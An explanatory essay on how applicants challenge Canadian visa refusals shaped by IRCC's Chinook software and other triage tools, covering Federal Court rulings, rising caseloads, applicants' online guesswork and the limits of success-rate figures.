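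A better objection is that Green generalises too far. People catch some kinds of error well. American officials who checked student names against a crime database removed about 60% of the matches as false, and the passenger-data system would be indefensible without its reviewers. Those staff were checking facts, and the evidence for Green's view is much stronger when a person has to second-guess a forecast, as when an officer sees a red rating and must decide whether the shopkeeper will go home. A law could therefore accept human review as a safeguard for identity matches and document checks, but require proof that it works before an agency relies on it for risk scores.

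Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would still allow algorithms and keep humans involved. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human checks work, and could use it only after public review and approval. Canada already does part of this by publishing impact assessments before launch. But its spousal tool had passed the required checks, and IRCC still did not notice that Haitian applicants were waiting twice as long, so tools also need monitoring after launch.

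The second step, public approval, may also work less well for visas than for welfare or policing, because most visa applicants live abroad and can't vote in the country that decides their cases. Voters worried about overstaying could approve a tool that refuses too many honest visitors, and the department could then cite their approval much as it now cites the officer's signature. It would be safer to give the power to approve visa tools to an independent regulator that must weigh applicants' losses as well as the host country's.

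## Challenging a decision in practice

If IRCC refuses the Nairobi shopkeeper a visa, she can ask the department to reconsider, apply again, or ask Canada's Federal Court to review the refusal. All three are easier if she knows why the officer refused her, which she can usually find out. Learning whether software played a part is much harder.

### What the file shows

IRCC has included officers' notes with most temporary visa refusals since July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals since May 2026. The department does this by choice. The Federal Court held in *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) that an applicant who wants the notes must ask for them. The policy did not initially cover electronic travel authorisations, according to Moving2Canada's *Refusals now include officer decision notes*. Applicants for these authorisations, which go through Canada's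 most automated system, therefore get less explanation than visa applicants, even though an officer makes every refusal.

The notes contain the officer's reasons but include little about how the file was handled beforehand. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told Jagannathan that the records contain no simple notation showing whether automated triage played a role. Zeynab Ziaie, the lawyer who commented on the invented job duties, has seen the wording of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. The department may flag few applicants, or officers may rarely write the flag down, and an applicant can't tell which from her own file.

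### The Chinook cases

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in British Columbia. An officer in Ankara refused him in March 2022, partly because his business plan forecast large first-year profits without naming any likely clients. Mr Haghshenas argued that the officer had used an AI tool, Chinook, to help reach the decision, and that no such decision could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

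The applicant lost his challenge. The judge considered the use of AI irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. The Federal Court had to ask only whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable, and the judge said that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

The judge in *Haghshenas* accepted that AI had assembled input for the decision, although IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government did not rebut the claims about it. The case is therefore not a reliable source on what Chinook does, but its reasoning would also apply to a far more capable system, provided an officer made the decision.

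Later applicants also failed when they challenged the software in general terms. In *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), decided two months after *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court considered another work permit refusal. Mr Raja argued that Chinook let officers work too fast to assess an application properly, but he had no evidence that it had made his officer miss anything important. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a 2024 case in which a woman argued that near-identical refusals for her whole family showed that nobody had read their applications. The judge replied that the family had sent the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In a 2025 visitor visa case, the court said that an applicant needs "clear evidence" that Chinook made a decision unfair or unreasonable.

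Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how the technology affected their cases but often cannot obtain the information they would need. Each day, IRCC also deletes the material that Chinook generates, including the spreadsheet and the officer's working notes, although an applicant may have 15 days or more to go to court.

### What stock reasons can prove

Applicants have done better when they challenged the officer's reasons rather than the software. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews two study permit cases from 2023, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, both decided by Justice Grammond. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly stock sentences that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge did not object to stock wording as such, but the court had to be satisfied that the officer had considered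 the facts of the case. He set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical.

Ms Khosravi had explained in detail why she wanted to study and change careers, and the officer answered with a stock sentence that showed no understanding of her plan. Justice Grammond said he did not know whether Chinook had caused the failure. He warned, in a passage that Prehar quotes, that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

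The fullest ruling so far is the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted its work. She wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada and start again. The officer saw no logical progression in this plan. The officer also thought her ties to Iran were weaker because her son was coming with her, but didn't explain why her husband staying behind counted for so little. The judge found both reasons unjustified and ordered a different officer to decide the application again.

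But Ms Mehrara, whom Ziaie represented, lost every argument about Chinook. She had asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that the officer had considered all the evidence. The judge kept the presumption but said that it should be easy to overcome when the evidence is important. If the officer's reasons don't address her study plan, she can show that the officer did not consider it without needing the spreadsheet.

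Challenging a refusal in court works for errors that appear in the written reasons, but it does little about automation bias. Suppose a risk indicator leads an officer to doubt a bank statement she would otherwise have accepted, and she writes a clear refusal that discusses the statement. A court would probably uphold the refusal because the reasons deal with the evidence, and nothing in them would show that the indicator had changed the result.

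Ms Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and her officer testified to not knowing what the indicators were. But the evidence showed that patterns found by the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, IRCC's fraud software, can become risk indicators in Chinook after a check for bias. IRCC gave an assurance that the tool's output does not go directly to deciding officers, but it can still reach them indirectly through these indicators. The judge said that deleting everything daily "may not reflect best practice", especially where risk indicators are present, but he did not order IRCC to stop. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the case from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, concludes that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology.

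Stock wording may also become a less useful clue that an officer gave an application little attention. An applicant can point to a pasted standard sentence when she challenges a decision. But a language model can easily write reasons that mention her brother, her shop and her bank balance, whether or not the officer has opened the file. Courts that treat specific reasons as a sign of human attention would then need other evidence of it, such as a record of which documents the officer opened.

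### Why nobody can appeal a triage result

Ansari told Jagannathan that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification. If Canada's visitor visa model does not approve the shopkeeper's eligibility, that is not a refusal, and her file goes to an officer. If the officer then refuses her, she can challenge the refusal, but the court will look at the officer's reasons, which may be good.

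An applicant harmed by a long wait can ask the court for mandamus, an order that compels the department to decide. Mandamus applications are increasing, according to CTV News' *Becoming unsustainable*. An order might get her a decision, but it could easily come after her planned visit, and it would leave the sorting rule in place for later applicants.

A group can sometimes bring a challenge that one applicant can't, by contesting a tool as a whole without having to show that it changed any particular decision. Campaigners did this in the court case that led Britain's Home Office to drop its streaming tool. But such a case is possible only if somebody finds out that the tool exists.

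### What applicants work out from each other

Without an official explanation, many applicants compare notes online. Das and colleagues studied these conversations alongside IRCC's impact assessment of the visitor visa model and the National Research Council's review of it. They sorted the contents of the official documents into bureaucratic process, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. They also collected 3,227 posts from June 2021 to September 2025 on five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 clusters by meaning, and the researchers read the posts in the three clusters specifically about visitor visas.

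One post was about a friend who had applied for a transit visa to spend about four hours in Canada on the way to Japan. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stopover, but the officer refused him because his finances were insufficient for the trip. The writer asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users answered such questions with rules of thumb about property, letters from employers and how much money to show.

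Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries between the official account and what applicants experience:

- **Epistemic.** The department's reviewers can read the model's rules, while applicants have to guess what officers want.
- **Jurisdictional.** The documents describe one procedure for everybody, while applicants suspect that their nationality, earlier visas or place of application changes how the department treats them.
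- **Temporal-relational.** The assessment rates the effects as moderate and reversible, while applicants describe delays that upset jobs and family plans. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them later.

The guessing produces more useful advice for people with ordinary cases than for people with unusual ones. The researchers warn that applicants who try to match imagined criteria may misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to verify and delay later applicants.

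The study provides little evidence about the model itself. The three clusters made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. People with a refusal or a long wait are more likely to post than people whose visas arrived on time, and the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts. They acknowledge that the posts do not represent public opinion. More importantly, the users rarely mentioned algorithms and could not have known how the model had sorted their files. The man with C$1,500, for example, may simply have had a strict officer.

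The auditor general's findings on Haitian applicants and Canada's tool for spousal applications better support the suspicion about nationality, although harder cases may partly explain why Haitian applicants waited longer.

### The rise in court cases

More applicants are going to court. The figures for new immigration cases come from National Magazine's *Calling on the feds to close the federal courts funding gap* and from Global News. The 2026 figure is the chief justice's forecast, reported in Global News' *Federal Court staff working weekends, vacations to keep up with cases*.

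| Year | New immigration cases at the Federal Court |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,424 |
| 2021 | About 9,700 |
| 2024 | 24,667 |
| 2025 | Over 28,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 33,000 |

Some lawyers partly blame automation. Jacqueline Bonisteel told Global News that officers now spend less time on each file, and that refusals that once showed some engagement with the evidence now consist of "canned lines". Andrew Koltun thinks IRCC is moving its backlog to the court. He won a review for an Afghan refugee, but the second decision copied the reasons from the first and repeated the mistake.

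IRCC denies that technology caused the increase. The immigration minister's press secretary pointed to record numbers of decisions and to more applications than Canada's immigration targets allow. Bonisteel accepts that demand and tighter targets could explain part of the rise.

The court figures can't settle the dispute because they count all challenges, whether or not the decision was bad. If the number of refusals doubled and the share of refused people who sued also doubled, cases would rise from 6,424 to about 25,700. That would account for most of the increase without any change in the quality of decisions. The total also includes cases about delay and deportation and, in 2026, more than 2,000 challenges to a new law that restricts late refugee claims.

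Timing does not help much either. Officers had used Chinook since 2018, and the number of cases was still normal in 2020, but the pandemic disrupted travel that year and may have hidden an effect. The lawyers' complaint also fits some tools better than others. A spreadsheet that offers standard refusal wording could plausibly make reasons worse. Software that only approves applications could make them worse only indirectly, for example if officers became more suspicious of the applications it did not approve.

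A better test would compare refusals from the same office before and after it adopted a tool, counting how many per thousand the court overturned and how many the department agreed to reopen. The reopened cases matter because the government often settles. But the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that nobody was yet tracking why study permit cases in a pilot scheme had ended in settlement or withdrawal.

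The increase weakens the remedy, whatever its cause. For each of the court's 44 judges, new immigration cases rose from about 146 in 2020 to about 640 in 2025. An applicant first needs leave, a judge's permission for a full hearing. Cédric Marin, an Ottawa lawyer, told CTV News that a decision on leave now takes six to 12 months, up from one to three. *Federal Court notes ‘historic backlog’ in update to immigration case guidelines* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court doubled the time applicants have to file their records, from 45 to 90 days. The latest federal budget included $58 million more for court administration, but *Lawyers unsure if extra funding can reduce massive caseload at Federal Court* (Baxter, 2026) reports that the court did not yet know how it could use the money to reduce the caseload. If the shopkeeper wants to attend her brother's wedding, a new application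 will usually be quicker than winning in court.

### Where the courts stay out

Applicants for US visas can almost never challenge a refusal in court. Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, judges do not review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. They make a narrow exception when a refusal burdens a US citizen's constitutional rights, but even then they generally accept any reason that looks lawful and honest. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), a US citizen challenged the refusal of her Salvadoran husband's visa. The government eventually said it believed he belonged to a gang, which he denied. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted, which leaves even fewer refusals open to review.

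If an American consular officer refuses a visa because of a misleading fraud flag, the applicant has no practical way to make the government reveal or defend the flag. She can apply again, but the flag may still be there.

A traveller who is refused an American travel authorisation can still apply for a full visa and explain herself to an officer, who can correct the software's error. If the officer wrongly refuses the visa, she has hardly any remedy. In Canada, a court can review an officer's refusal but pays little attention to the software that shaped it. An applicant's chance of getting a mistake corrected depends at least as much on the country's courts as on how much of the decision is automated.

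### What success rates reveal

Figures on how often challenges succeed are incomplete. The CBA minutes record that judges dismissed about 90% of cases in the study permit pilot at the leave stage, and that about 34% opted out of the pilot and about 28% opted in. These percentages can't all refer to the same group of cases. The chief justice told Global News that almost 1,000 cases had been granted hearings, while more than 14,000 arrived in the first half of 2026. A success rate can't be calculated from these numbers because many of those cases were still waiting for an answer.

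Settlements can make refusals look sounder than they were. Suppose 100 people go to court, the government agrees to reopen the 30 refusals hardest to defend, and judges dismiss 63 of the other 70. The court would report a 90% dismissal rate, although at least 30 of the 100 applicants got a new decision. Settlements also affect which cases judges decide. Prehar says many early challenges to Chinook ended in settlement, and believes the government chose *Haghshenas* as a test case.

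Even an accurate success rate would be a poor measure of how many refusals are false. In the invented caseload, officers refused 13,200 people, of whom 55% would have gone home on time. Suppose 3% of everyone refused went to court, judges dismissed 90% of those cases without a hearing, and half the rest won. About 20 people would succeed, or 5% of those who sued. Most people with a false refusal would never have gone to court, and many who did would have lost because the officer's reasons were adequate. Winning would not prove a refusal false either, because the court decides whether the reasons were adequate and sends the case back to another officer, who may refuse again.

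Reapplications are no easier to interpret. If everyone refused in the invented caseload applied again and an officer judged each file afresh, 68% would get a visa, and more than a quarter of those would go on to breach its conditions. Real applicants also change their evidence or plans between attempts, so the first refusal and the later grant may both be correct.

Neither route can reveal wrongful grants, because nobody who is wrongly granted a visa will challenge the decision. A department that relies only on challenges to find its mistakes will therefore miss these, along with some wrongful refusals. It can also lose fewer cases in court by writing better reasons without making better decisions. British inspectors avoided both problems by selecting files at random, both grants and refusals, and rereading the evidence.
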